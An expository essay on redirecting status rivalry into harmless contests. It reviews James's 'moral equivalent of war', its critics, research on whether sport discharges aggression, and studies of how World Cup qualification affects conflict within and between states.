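# Redirecting status rivalry into harmless contests: the idea, the evidence and its use in the competition over AI

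## What does it mean to redirect rivalry, and who proposed it?

Redirecting rivalry means moving a competition for honour from a setting where it does damage to one where it does little or none. People who recommend it assume that nobody will talk human beings out of wanting to stand higher than their neighbours, but they think that what people compete over can change. The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the idea its best-known form in 1910, when he called for a "moral equivalent of war". Other writers have since proposed sport, science, space travel, foreign aid and money-making as outlets for rivalry. The question of how to redirect rivalry has now returned because a handful of companies and at least two large states are competing to be first in artificial intelligence.

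Suppose two young drivers in a small town race each other at night on the ring road, each wanting to be known as the fastest driver in town. Both want status, which is standing in the eyes of others and exists only relative to people ranked above or below. First place is therefore a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. If both drivers got faster cars, neither would gain anything, because there would still be only one first place. If somebody then opened a drag strip outside town, with a clock and a Friday crowd, the drivers would have a new arena, a field of competition with its own measure of winning. Redirection would mean moving their rivalry to the strip, with their wish for status as strong as before.

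The strip may or may not make the ring road safer. If drivers stop racing on the road, the strip is a substitute for the dangerous contest. It is a complement if they tune their engines for Friday and then race each other home, because the new contest has then left the old rivalry as strong as before or strengthened it. The strip could be popular and well run in either case. We therefore need to ask of any such scheme both whether the new contest does some good in itself and whether it weakens the old one, since success on the first count is almost no evidence of success on the second.

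### James's argument

*The Moral Equivalent of War* (James, 1910), first delivered as a speech at Stanford University in 1906, begins with a puzzle about the American Civil War. James writes that hardly any Americans would vote to replace the war in their history with a peaceful transition, because they treasure what it left behind. Yet he says none of them would start another civil war in cold blood to gain a similar store of memories.

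James gives two reasons why people do not stay calm about war. The first is that they inherit a taste for it. Early men hunted neighbouring tribes for profit and excitement. The more warlike tribes survived, and their descendants have an "innate pugnacity" and a love of glory that thousands of years of peace would not breed out. The second is public opinion, which he thinks no ruler can withstand once it favours war strongly enough. Both governments began the Boer War with a bluff from which they could not back down. In 1898 American newspapers had printed the word "war" in letters three inches high for three months before President McKinley gave way and fought Spain.

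The pacifists of James's day argued against war by describing its horrors and calculating its expense. James was a pacifist himself, but he thought both arguments were useless. Horror is part of war's attraction ("The horrors make the fascination"), and militarists already admitted that war was bestial and expensive. As James described their case, they thought war was worth it because it protects mankind from its own softness. He took this view seriously enough to work through two writers who held it. Homer Lea, an American general, measured the health of nations by their readiness to fight, and S. R. Steinmetz saw war as God's test of all of a people's virtues. James thought such books reflected people's unwillingness to accept a future in which slow evolution settles the fate of nations without any drama, or to lose the greatest opportunity for human effort. He thought that opponents of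 war who want to be heard have to grant all that and then "move the point", advice he borrowed from the essayist John Jay Chapman.

James modelled the phrase "moral equivalent of war" on the "mechanical equivalent of heat", the physicists' figure for how much work produces a given quantity of heat. He never gives an exchange rate between war and its replacement, though the analogy suggests there should be one.

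He does supply the premise on which every later scheme of redirection depends. Military pride and ambition, he writes, are "only specifications of a more general competitive passion", its first form but not necessarily its last. Men are now proud to belong to a nation that conquers, and he asks why they should not come to be proud of one that excels in some other respect, and ashamed of one that is vile. If people want national honour, and conquest is only the customary way to get it, then other achievements could also provide it.

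James proposed replacing military conscription with drafting all young people, for a certain number of years, into an "army enlisted against *Nature*". They would work in coal mines, on freight trains, on fishing fleets in December, and at road-building, dishwashing and the construction of skyscraper frames. He had the rich especially in mind, because he thought it shameful that some people have nothing but toil while others never experience it. He wanted the "gilded youths" to serve too and come home with "healthier sympathies and soberer ideas". He believed that wars would continue until somebody organised a discipline of this kind.

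James's plan involves little rivalry, since the conscripts don't compete at jobs such as dishwashing. They acquire hardihood, discipline and a sense of having served, which are the virtues of war, whereas his passage on competitive passion is about nations outdoing one another. James seems to have thought that the one would support the other, but he did not explain how. *National-Mindedness and International-Mindedness* (Mead, 1929) treats the plan more as an illustration of the kind of experience a peaceful society has to provide than as a proposal to enact soon, and that is probably the fairest reading. *In Search of a Moral Equivalent of War* (Livingston, 2018), the introduction to a symposium on the essay, reports an interpretation by the historian Trygve Throntveit that connects service and rivalry more closely. On this interpretation, the hunger for war grows out of the desire for esteem,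 so service can satisfy the same desire wherever the community honours it.

James is also hard to place between the two theories that later divided this subject. On the drive-discharge model, aggression builds up inside people or groups, and harmless outlets use it up. On the culture-pattern model, people learn aggression, so warlike games and war rise and fall together. James's talk of pugnacity in "bone and marrow" sounds like the first model. In 1904 he told a peace congress, as quoted by Livingston, that "We must cheat our foe", meaning human bellicosity, and not try to change its nature. But he never claims in the 1910 essay that a winter on a fishing boat drains off a store of aggression. He relies there on education, "skilful" propaganda and the power of common belief, which "grasps the individual as in a vise". That is much nearer to the second model. On that model, his plan carries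 a risk he did not discuss, because a country that drills its young in obedience and contempt of softness has gone some way towards preparing them for war.

Contemporaries of James disputed his premises. E. L. Godkin, the editor of *The Nation*, had argued in 1897 that war improves nobody's character, and that its admirers dwell on the soldier's death and forget that his job is to kill. *The Unhabitual Ideal* (Klug, 2012) sets this argument against James and concludes that, if Godkin was right, war has no moral benefit for which to find an equivalent. The philosopher John Dewey thought that only a man who had led a sheltered life could suppose that most people need a substitute for fighting, given how hard they already fight to live. Mead thought James had exaggerated the love of violence. In his view, films and detective stories satisfy most people's appetite for it, and if slaughter were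 so attractive, the leagues that campaign for bigger armies and navies would find their work easier and cheaper.

On Mead's account, war offers unity against an enemy. As a test, he suggested having ten or fifteen acquaintances discuss somebody they all admire, then somebody they all dislike, and noticing during which conversation the company feels warmer. This is awkward for an army enlisted against nature, because a coal seam isn't an enemy that anyone can humiliate or displace in a ranking. John Kaag (2009), in *A Call to Arms?*, makes the related point that James leaves open what kind of political unity people could build without the threat of attack.

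### Older and later versions

Others, including some in James's own circle, had similar ideas before he did. Fischer (2018), in *The Moral Equivalent of War*, compares James's essay with other writing from the peace movement before the First World War and finds that the essay, including its idea of a youth army, was "at best a minor variation on commonly held themes".

This family of ideas is much older than that movement. In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman traced how European thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who no longer trusted sermons to restrain destructive passions, proposed setting one passion against another. Francis Bacon compared this to hunting beast with beast. In time they settled on the love of gain to restrain ambition and the lust for power, because they thought a man who pursues money is steady and predictable.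 Montesquieu hoped that commerce would also make rulers gentler. This approach is related to redirection but differs from it because it uses greed to restrain ambition, whereas James wanted to give ambition a new object.

John Maynard Keynes came closer in the last chapter of his *General Theory* (1936). He wrote that the chance to make a private fortune can direct dangerous human inclinations into comparatively harmless channels, and that without it those inclinations may lead to cruelty and the reckless pursuit of personal power. He thought it better that a man should "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". He conceded that the first is sometimes a means to the second, but said it is sometimes at least an alternative. In the vocabulary above, wealth may be a complement to domination or a substitute for it. Keynes added that the game would work just as well for much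 lower stakes once the players were used to them. James, by contrast, had first proposed voluntary poverty as a moral equivalent, in lectures he published in 1902. Klug connects this proposal with James's dislike of a culture that worshipped property.

The phrase was used in politics for a long time. According to Livingston, people have credited the essay with inspiring both Franklin Roosevelt's Civilian Conservation Corps and Benito Mussolini's Battle for Grain. The Corps, which Roosevelt founded in 1933, put roughly three million young men to work on forests, parks and soil. They were mostly unemployed volunteers rather than rich young men, and the army ran their camps. Their work is evidence on the first of the two questions but not the second, since no one designed the Corps to draw off a rivalry with another country. Mussolini's campaign, which began in 1925, raised Italian wheat production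 and was full of martial pageantry. Growing its own wheat, if anything, leaves a country better able to fight, and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told American television viewers that saving energy would be the "moral equivalent of war". By then the phrase meant little more than a large common effort. Carter was asking for sacrifice, and the idea no longer involved any competitive passion.

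### Lippmann's objection

As a young man, the journalist Walter Lippmann praised James for seeing that a reformer must offer attractive virtues in exchange for attractive vices. Even then, he admitted in *A Preface to Politics* (1913) that a moral equivalent looks "pale like the stuff of which dreams are made" beside the solidity of a policeman's club.

Fifteen years later, after the First World War, Lippmann published "The Political Equivalent of War" (1928), whose title replaces James's "moral" with "political". War may train character, but it also settles disputes, such as who rules a province, whether a treaty stands, or whether part of a country may leave. James had proposed another way to develop the military virtues but no other way to settle these disputes. Sending young men to work in mines would not decide who rules a disputed province. Lippmann concluded that peace requires institutions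 with the authority to settle such questions, and to change the settlement later without bloodshed. James's own opening example, the American Civil War, supports this argument. The war left Americans with sacred memories, but it also ended slavery and secession, which putting young men to work building roads would not have done.

Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent struggle, later based his career on a similar premise. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Making the Abolition of War a Realistic Goal* gives his list of hard facts that peace workers rarely face, including that conflicts of some type will always exist. He told an interviewer, in remarks quoted by Peace Magazine, that protest does not end war and that people give up war when they have "something else they can do more effectively".

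The best defence of James is that he never meant the moral equivalent to prevent war on its own. Livingston credits Fischer with showing that James saw it as a companion to the legal system of international arbitration that pacifists were demanding. In his 1904 speech, James urged his audience to seize every pretext for arbitration as well as to invent new outlets for heroic energy. His defenders could add that courts and treaties fail partly because backing down is humiliating. If two governments could divide a disputed province but neither can bear to look like the loser, another source of honour makes the compromise easier to accept. Redirection would still have a smaller role than the slogan implies, and Fischer herself suspects that once arbitration is secure, only "a niche problem" remains for a moral equivalent to solve. Lippmann's point seems right when the rivals want the disputed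 thing itself, but it weakens the more they want the honour of winning it.

### Four conditions

James's argument and the objections to it suggest what would have to be true for redirection to make a dangerous rivalry safer.

1. The rivalry is really about status. If the two drivers use the ring road because they are late for work, or because there is money on the race, a drag strip offers them nothing that they were after. Most real rivalries are mixtures, so this is a matter of degree.

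2. Rivals and onlookers accept the new arena as counting. Status exists in other people's opinion, and no organiser can decree it. James knew that military men regarded the peaceful utopias of his time with scorn, and one former congressman wrote to him, as Klug recounts, that only compulsory military service would breed the virtues he wanted.

3. The by-products of the new contest are harmless, or at least much less harmful than those of the old one. Later critics of James have objected to his war on nature for just this reason, on ecological grounds. A contest may also leave behind skills, machines or habits that are useful in the dangerous arena, as faster engines are on the ring road.

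4. Competing in the new arena lowers effort or hostility in the dangerous one. It might do so because outlets discharge stored aggression, as the ethologist Konrad Lorenz later held, or more prosaically because time, money and talent are finite and the drivers are at the strip. It might also do the reverse, which was George Orwell's view of international sport. The only way to find out is to watch the ring road: a full grandstand is evidence for the second condition and leaves this one open.

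## Does harmless competition use up aggression?

The simplest account of how a game could prevent a war is the drive-discharge model, in which the aggression people release on a football pitch is no longer available for the battlefield. Psychologists call this release catharsis, after Aristotle's word for tragedy's effect on the audience's emotions.

The model rests mainly on the writings of Sigmund Freud, as *Veterans and aggression* (Pardeck, 1982) notes. When Albert Einstein asked Freud in 1932 how mankind might escape war, Freud replied that nobody could get rid of aggressive impulses, and that it would be enough to divert them so that they need not be expressed in war. But he put his hopes in emotional ties between people, not in sport.

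Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian student of animal behaviour, argued that sport gives people a safe way to release aggression. In *On Aggression*, published in English in 1966, he described male cichlid fish that attacked their own mates when there were no rivals in the tank. An aquarium keeper could save the female by giving the male a neighbour to threaten. Lorenz thought that humans also need an outlet for their aggression. The journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Battle fatigue*, quotes his view that the main function of sport today is "the cathartic discharge of the aggressive urge". Lorenz added that the Olympics and other international contests give nations an outlet for their "collective militant enthusiasm".

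According to the culture-pattern model, children who learn that aggression brings praise in one part of life also behave aggressively in others. The psychologist Albert Bandura, the model's best-known defender, accepted that humans have a biological capacity for rage, but argued that learning largely determines how often they act on it and against whom.

These models lead to opposite predictions about sport and war. If the drive-discharge model is right and every society generates roughly the same amount of aggression, societies with a lot of rough sport should have less aggression left for fighting, so warlike sports should be most common among peaceful peoples. Within a single country, such sports should lose popularity during a war, because the war already releases aggression. If the culture-pattern model is right, a people that admires toughness will show it in both its sports and its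 wars. Warlike sports should then be more common in societies that fight more wars, and the two should rise and fall together over time.

### Sipes's twenty societies

The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested these predictions in 1973. He used ethnographers' descriptions of twenty societies, ten warlike and ten relatively peaceful, to check whether each played combative sports. Researchers in this area count a sport as combative if opponents can make contact and try either to inflict real or symbolic injury or to gain territory on the field. They also count any game that is plainly a mock war. Boxing and rugby qualify, but a foot race doesn't.

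Nine of the ten warlike societies had combative sports, compared with two of the ten peaceful ones. If sport and war were unrelated, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would mean that every warlike society had such sports and no peaceful one did. Horgan gives the Aztecs and the Plains Indians as examples of warlike peoples with rough games. Sipes later reported that the pattern also holds over time, with boxing, hockey and football gaining popularity when nations are at war and losing it in peacetime. If Lorenz's account were correct, the pattern should have been the reverse.

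Sipes's sample of twenty societies is small, and he chose equal numbers of warlike and peaceful ones, although peaceful societies are rare and he had trouble finding any. Ember and Ember (2004) report in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* that among societies that no outside power had forced to stop fighting, fewer than 10 percent had little or no war, and more than 70 percent fought every year. A correlation from a sample that is half peaceful therefore shows the direction of the relationship better than its size. Neighbouring peoples also copy one another's games and quarrels, so the twenty societies may not be twenty independent cases.

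Later work supports the same conclusion. Garry Chick, John Loy and Andrew Miracle reappraised the question in 1997, using the terms "catharsis" and "spillover". Deaner and Smith (2012), in *Sex Differences in Sports Across 50 Societies*, cite them for the finding that societies with combative games tend to have frequent homicide as well as frequent war. The homicide result is another problem for Lorenz's view, which implies that people who release aggression in both sport and war should commit fewer murders.

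### When the fighting stops

A better test than comparing warlike and peaceful peoples would be to stop a society's wars and see what happens to its aggression. Colonial powers did this to many of the peoples whom anthropologists later described. If people have a fixed amount of aggression to release, these societies should have become more aggressive in other ways. If parents instead train boys to be aggressive because the community needs warriors, that training should have faded once the wars ended.

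Carol and Melvin Ember looked for this in a worldwide sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. Two people who did not know the hypotheses rated each society from ethnographers' accounts, and the Embers kept only the ratings on which the two closely agreed. The 23 pacified societies gave boys less training for aggression in late childhood than the 94 that had not been pacified. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about four times in a hundred. A test that counted gaps in either direction, rather than only the predicted one, would roughly double the p-value and put it above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

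An obvious alternative explanation is that gentle peoples were easier to pacify. The Embers tried to rule this out by comparing societies that outsiders had pacified more than ten years before anyone first described them with societies pacified later. The early group trained boys less for aggression (p = 0.041, again one-tailed), as expected if the training fades with time. The Embers call this unequivocal, which seems too strong, because gentle peoples might also have given in sooner, and colonial rule brought courts, schools and missionaries as well as an end to raiding. The ratings also describe what parents taught, which is only indirect evidence of what their sons felt. Still, none of this suggests that aggression builds up when it has no outlet.

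Evidence from the aftermath of major wars also counts against Lorenz. If fighting used up aggression, countries should be unusually peaceful at home once a war ends. Dane Archer and Rosemary Gartner compared national homicide rates before and after major wars and found in 1984 that they tend to rise, in victorious nations as well as defeated ones. Pardeck's study of veterans likewise favoured the view that exposure to aggression increases it. War changes countries in many other ways, so these findings don't prove that people learn violence from exposure to it, but they do make it hard to believe that fighting uses up aggression.

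### What a correlation across societies cannot show

Towns with many car enthusiasts will have more drag strips and more illegal street racing, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that the strips cause the racing. Even with such a correlation, closing a strip might send some of its customers back to racing on the streets.

Sipes's result has the same weakness. It is strong evidence against the idea that all peoples have about the same amount of aggression and differ only in where they direct it. But if some societies produce far more aggression than others, they could have more war and more rough sport even if every match discharged a little. A defender of Lorenz could argue this, but it would concede a lot, because the defender must then explain why societies differ so much, and the obvious explanation is culture.

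Another possibility is that games are practice for fighting. The anthropologist Michelle Scalise Sugiyama and colleagues searched accounts of hunter-gatherers for team contact games and checked the games for eight movements that raiders use, such as dodging, grappling, parrying and striking. They found usable descriptions for 46 culture regions. In 39 of them, individual games combined four or more of these movements, according to the University of Oregon's *Early societies used games to prepare them for war, study finds*. If games do build fighting skill, combative sports complement war by producing better raiders. The overlap alone doesn't show that games build this skill, since almost any rough team game involves running, catching and throwing.

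Cornell, in *On War and Games in the Ancient World*, doubts that sport prepared Greeks and Romans for war in any important way. The Theban general Epaminondas, a good athlete himself, told his fellow citizens to train in the war camp rather than in the wrestling school. Euripides asked whether men fight their enemies with a discus in their hands. Team contact games hardly existed in the ancient world outside Sparta, where young men fought unarmed for possession of a piece of ground. Sparta was also the most militarised Greek state, so its game is consistent with both the rehearsal theory and the culture-pattern model.

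Roman citizens mostly watched gladiators fight rather than fighting themselves. After his wars in Dacia, the emperor Trajan put on games that lasted 123 days and involved more than 10,000 gladiators, which must be among the largest displays of violence ever staged for the public. Within a few years he was at war with Parthia. One emperor's career isn't a controlled experiment, but if watching violence uses up aggression, as the drive-discharge model implies, it is hard to think of a better opportunity for it to have done so.

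The most careful defence of catharsis comes from Heelas (1983), in *Anthropological Perspectives on Violence*, who gives up most of Lorenz's version. Heelas accepts that aggressive arousal can fade by itself and that there is no evidence of a drive that stays stored until it is satisfied. But he thinks release can happen when people are already frustrated, their society normally forbids them to show their frustration, and the outlet does not glorify aggression. His example is the Utku, an Inuit people who disapprove of anger and beat their dogs. He expects a violent pastime to strengthen aggression where it matches what the society already admires.

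On this view, Sipes's warlike societies are the wrong place to look for catharsis. Horgan describes a modern case that would fit Heelas's account better. Airsoft, a war game played with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, began in Japan, which has a pacifist constitution and strict gun laws. Some American players told Horgan that Japanese men enjoy it because real soldiering is closed to them. But he also met American players who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq and now played war at weekends, which is hard to explain as a substitute for an experience they had missed. Heelas's account may be true of some people and some pastimes, but it would not help much with a rivalry between proud, well-armed states whose citizens already admire the qualities that such contests display.

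### Punching bags

Experiments on individuals can avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who gets the outlet. Brad Bushman, an American psychologist, ran the best-known ones. In his 2002 study, *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, 600 students wrote an essay and received insulting comments on it, supposedly from another student. One group then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly for a couple of minutes. Afterwards the students played a reaction-time game in which they could punish their critic with blasts of noise. Bushman measured aggression by the loudness and length of the blasts.

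The students who had hit the bag while picturing their critic's face were the angriest and the most aggressive, the opposite of what we would expect if hitting things discharged anger. Those who had hit it for exercise were less aggressive, and those who had sat and done nothing were the least aggressive.

Believing in catharsis did not make it work either. In an earlier experiment by Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack, published in 1999, some students read a message claiming that aggressive action is a good way to get rid of anger. After hitting the bag, they were more aggressive than students who had read the opposite message.

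Laboratory noise blasts are much milder than real violence, and two minutes with a punching bag is much shorter than a season of football, but broader evidence supports Bushman's finding. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It separated activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, from activities that excite it, such as jogging, cycling and hitting a bag. Calming activities reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (g = -0.63, 95 percent interval from -0.82 to -0.43). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did a calming activity would score lower than roughly 74 percent of people who did not. Exciting activities had an average effect of almost exactly zero (g = -0.02, from -0.13 to 0.09).

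The effect varied by activity. Jogging tended to make people angrier than that average suggests, while ball games and physical education classes tended to make them less angry. The researchers suggested that an element of play might be what helps. This doesn't support Lorenz's theory, because if people had a store of aggression to empty, attacking a bag should work at least as well as a friendly game of volleyball. It also doesn't show that a contest for the honour of one's group would reduce anger. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, competitive games helped to turn two groups of boys at a summer camp into enemies.

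Many people still believe that sport discharges aggression, though most of the evidence for this has not held up. In 1988 the sociologist Robert Nisbet was still arguing that hockey and boxing relieve pressures that once had no outlets except wars, bedlams and public hangings (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Nisbet on how violent, contact sports like football redirect people's energies away*). *Beliefs in symbolic catharsis* (Wann, Carlson and colleagues, 1999) found the belief especially among people involved in aggressive sports. They may be describing a real effect, since Heelas points out that an aggressive act can leave a person physically calmer and that this relief is pleasant. But the pleasure also rewards the aggression, which gives the person a reason to repeat it.

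### Redirection without discharge

James's scheme depends on fewer assumptions than Lorenz's. James wanted to change what men were proud of, which could work even if aggression does not build up and need release. Competing also does not seem to use up the wish for status; a driver who wins at the drag strip on Friday may well want to win again the next week.

Harmless contests might reduce violence by changing what a community honours. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, found that small-scale societies that offer fighters more benefits also lose more people to conflict. Nawata (2019), in *A glorious warrior in war*, studied the connection between honour, rewards for warriors and conflict in a sample of 186 societies. If young men fight partly for reputation, giving them another way to gain it could make fighting less attractive.

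But the causation may run the other way, because peoples with dangerous neighbours need warriors and so reward them. The Embers' results suggest that the wars end first and the upbringing of boys changes afterwards. A society under threat may be unable to stop honouring its soldiers, however many other heroes it has.

Sport might also settle the question of who is stronger. Deaner and Smith describe a hypothesis that athletic contests are competitions for physical status that reveal the competitors' qualities in public, at less risk than unrestrained combat. Two rivals who have wrestled in front of the village may no longer need to fight to find out who would win, even if the loser is still angry. This works only if the match tests the same abilities as the fight would, which is plausible for two wrestlers and much less so for two countries with different armies.

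A new contest may instead reduce violence simply by keeping people busy. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna showed in 2009 that assaults in the United States fall on evenings when violent films draw large audiences. This is probably because people in a cinema are not drinking or fighting, rather than because of catharsis. The drop continued after midnight, probably because the audience had drunk less. Between states this effect must be small unless the substitute contest is very expensive, since a football World Cup occupies only 26 players from each country and does not tie up its army.

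## Does international sport replace conflict between states or provoke it?

Pierre de Coubertin, who founded the modern Olympic Games in the 1890s, believed that competing in sport would make nations friendlier. Project Syndicate's *Football is War* calls this idea "a romantic fiction".

The Olympics also come with a formal truce. In ancient Greece, it protected the sanctuary at Olympia and the people travelling to it but did not require cities to stop fighting elsewhere. The International Olympic Committee revived the truce in a more ambitious form in the 1990s, and the United Nations General Assembly now asks its members to observe it at every Games. Russia has broken it three times. It was at war with Georgia on the day the 2008 Games opened, it seized Crimea between its own Winter Olympics and Paralympics in 2014, and it invaded Ukraine four days after the 2022 Winter Games closed. These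 cases show that the truce doesn't stop a government that has decided to fight, but they don't show whether the contests themselves make governments more or less inclined to fight.

George Orwell thought international sport made conflict between states worse. The football club Dynamo Moscow toured Britain in the autumn of 1945, and Orwell argued in *The Sporting Spirit* that the visit could only have damaged Anglo-Soviet relations. He had heard that two players came to blows at the Arsenal match. The two sides had also quarrelled over whether Arsenal was really an England team. McNally points out in *(No) Danger Here* that Orwell hadn't attended any of the matches.

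Orwell's argument does not depend much on the tour. People on a village green can play for fun, he wrote, but once they feel that a defeat would disgrace some larger group, "the most savage combative instincts are aroused". He worried less about the players than about the spectators, who believe for a while that kicking a ball is a test of national virtue. He called international sport "war minus the shooting". In his view, football meets the second of the four conditions for redirection too well, because everybody accepts that it counts and so a defeat hurts.

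Orwell overstated his case when he called sport an "unfailing" cause of ill-will. The journalist Alex Massie replied that sport can lead to hatred but does not have to, and that the notorious cases are rare. Orwell himself conceded that sport was not a main cause of international rivalry, and that big-time sport was probably another effect of whatever had produced nationalism. That leaves his narrower claim that matches add to existing hostility.

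### Countries that only just qualified

It is hard to test this by comparing countries that go to World Cups with countries that don't, because they also differ in size, wealth and much else. Ideally, an experimenter would choose at random which countries went. Andrew Bertoli, an American political scientist, noticed that selection through the qualifying rounds had, by accident, come close to being random.

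Between 1958 and 2010, most World Cup teams qualified by playing a series of matches against a few other countries and finishing high enough in the table. Bertoli compared the countries that finished just above the cut with those just below it. In his illustration, Switzerland qualifies with 15 points and Portugal misses out with 14. One deflected shot can make that difference, so which of the two qualifies is more or less random. He used only countries within two points of each other, roughly what a single result is worth, which left 142. Those that qualified and those that missed out were similar in their politics, economies, populations and past aggression.

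He measured aggression by the number of militarized interstate disputes each country started. In such a dispute, one state openly threatens, displays or uses force against another. Political scientists often count these disputes because wars are too rare for most statistical tests.

The countries that qualified became much more aggressive in the year of the World Cup. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Bertoli found less than 1 percent of the time. Their disputes were also more serious over the following two years, and 72 percent aimed to change the status quo, compared with 54 percent for the countries that had missed out. Bertoli repeated the comparison with 78 countries that had narrowly qualified for or missed regional championships, such as the European Championship and the Africa Cup of Nations, and again found that the qualifiers became more aggressive.

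He also looked at pairs of countries that had played each other at the World Cup. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), nine of these pairs had at least one dispute before the tournament and 14 did afterwards, and the total number of disputes rose from 9 to 21.

This second result is much weaker than the first. It compares the same pairs before and after a tournament, with no random assignment to show what would have happened if they had not met. The numbers are also small. If each of the 30 disputes was equally likely to fall before or after the match, a split at least this lopsided towards the later period would happen about 2% of the time. But hostile countries tend to have several disputes in a row, so the 30 are not independent. If we count pairs instead, the split is 9 against 14, which could easily be luck.

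The main result is better, but it is about fairly minor hostilities. The standard data rank each dispute by the most serious action a state took, from 1 for a threat of force to 20 for starting a war. The median was 15 (a seizure) for the qualifiers and 11 (fortifying a border) for the others. A seizure may mean no more than impounding a foreign fishing boat. The qualifiers did launch direct attacks more often, but Bertoli did not show that World Cups cause wars. His results also come from countries on the edge of qualifying, and Brazil or Germany might react differently to a tournament they nearly always reach.

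The result is more believable because countries where football is the favourite sport account for it. The United States, for example, showed no change. If a hidden flaw in the comparison had caused the gap, it would not obviously vary with football's popularity. The effect was also larger in non-democracies, whose governments, Bertoli notes, have often used sport to build support for aggressive policies. Dividing 142 countries into smaller groups makes each estimate less certain, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact size of each effect.

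This evidence counts against Lorenz's idea that sport provides a harmless outlet for aggression, because the countries that went to the World Cup had that outlet and caused more conflict than those that did not go.

### Trade between opponents

Bertoli and his colleague George Yin later used a better lottery to study opponents: the draw that decides which countries face each other in the World Cup group stage. According to Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018), they had trade figures for 486 pairs of countries that played each other between 1930 and 2014. They compared these pairs with those that would have met in computer-simulated draws.

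Trade fell during the World Cup year for 41 percent of the pairs of countries that played each other. Bertoli and Yin estimated that playing each other had raised the chance of a fall by 12 percent, or by 17 percent where football was the favourite sport in both countries. If the 12 percent is a relative increase, trade would have fallen for about 37 percent of the pairs anyway, so the match made the difference for only four or five pairs in every hundred. A fall could also be very small.

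Bertoli reports in *Politics on the Podium* that the losing countries seem to have imported less from the countries that beat them. The losers appear to have felt humiliated, as Orwell would have predicted, rather than accepted the result.

### Fewer killings at home

Within countries, the results are much more encouraging. In *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2020) used surveys that happened to be under way when national football teams in sub-Saharan Africa won important matches. They compared people surveyed in the days just before a victory with people surveyed just after. Those surveyed after were 37 percent less likely to identify mainly with their ethnic group and 30 percent more likely to trust people of other ethnicities.

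In an earlier version, by Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2018), draws, defeats and wins in friendly matches had no clear effect. Wins against traditional rivals and wins by ethnically mixed teams had larger effects than other wins. Winning did not make people fonder of their president or more hopeful about the economy, so the effect was not simply due to a good mood.

The researchers then studied violence, using much the same method as Bertoli. They examined 101 cases in which a country could still qualify for the Africa Cup of Nations going into its last qualifying match. For the 2012 tournament, Mali failed to beat Liberia but still qualified by a one-goal difference, while Cape Verde and Zimbabwe went out. Countries that narrowly qualified had 9 percent fewer episodes of civil conflict over the following months than those that narrowly failed.

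The result hardly changed when the researchers left out the weeks of the tournament itself, so people were not simply too busy watching football to fight. Incidents with 50 or more deaths also became less common, so newspapers do not seem to have been too full of football to report the fighting.

Mead's point about unity against an enemy fits this result better than redirection does, because the ethnic groups in these countries were on the same side against foreigners, rather than competing against each other at football instead of fighting. A football match can apparently supply a little of that unity without anyone being killed. The drive-discharge model does not fit, because under that model a hard-fought defeat should discharge as much aggression as a win.

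People who believe football can make peace usually cite the Ivory Coast, which qualified for its first World Cup in 2005 during a civil war. The Jerusalem Post's *Can soccer bring peace* quotes a television advertisement in which the president calls a truce because the team has qualified. The warring sides signed a peace agreement in 2007. But the team went to the World Cup again in 2010, and within months a disputed election led to a second civil war. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues argue more modestly that the good feeling may last long enough to give politicians a chance to negotiate. The American Economic Association's *Nation building through sports* (2020) adds that the effect may not carry over to other places, and that victory in the 2019 women's World Cup did little to heal political divisions in the United States.

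### Immigrants and refugees

It is less clear that a national team's victories benefit immigrants. In *Sports nationalism and xenophobia*, Pinto (2024) matched the German men's team's results from 2014 to 2018 with a daily record of attacks on immigrants, including arson, assaults and graffiti. Attacks were about 56 percent more frequent in the two days after a defeat than after a win or a draw, and about 30 percent more frequent than on ordinary days. They fell after victories, but this effect was smaller and became uncertain when Pinto compared the days immediately before and after the same match.

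These estimates depend on one team's defeats over five years, when attacks were unusually common. Still, they fit the experience of Mesut Özil, a German player of Turkish descent who won the World Cup in 2014. After Germany's early exit in 2018, he complained, "I am German when we win, but I am an immigrant when we lose."

In Africa, winning seems to have the opposite effect on attitudes to outsiders. Bertoli describes a study by Leah Rosenzweig and Yang-Yang Zhou, who found that a win, compared with a loss, strengthened the bonds between fellow citizens but worsened their attitudes to refugees. The difference may be that Germany's team included the sons of immigrants, so Germans could share a victory with them, whereas refugees in African countries had no such part in their host country's win. Bertoli also mentions research on Liverpool, where hate crimes fell after the Egyptian striker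 Mohamed Salah joined the club in 2017. But three black players received racist abuse after missing penalties for England in the Euro 2020 final.

Stronger national identity can explain most of these results, both good and bad. A big match reminds people that they belong to a nation, and they become warmer towards anyone they see as a fellow member. In the African surveys, this warmth extended to compatriots from other ethnic groups. It does not extend to people in neighbouring countries, and a government that wants a dispute with a neighbour may find the public more willing to support it. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues warned that less violence within countries might come with more conflict between them. The same tournament could well have both effects, since Bertoli found that countries that qualified for regional championships, including the Africa Cup of Nations, became more aggressive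 abroad.

So international football seems to add to rivalry between states, though probably only slightly. A government might reasonably accept that if it faces a civil war at home and has no serious enemies abroad, but the trade-off would be much worse for two hostile nuclear powers.

### The Football War

El Salvador and Honduras played each other three times in June 1969 in qualifying for the 1970 World Cup, and went to war the next month. World Soccer Talk's *World Cup can bring fractured nations together* (2018) repeats the usual account, in which a bad-tempered match set off riots that led to the war.

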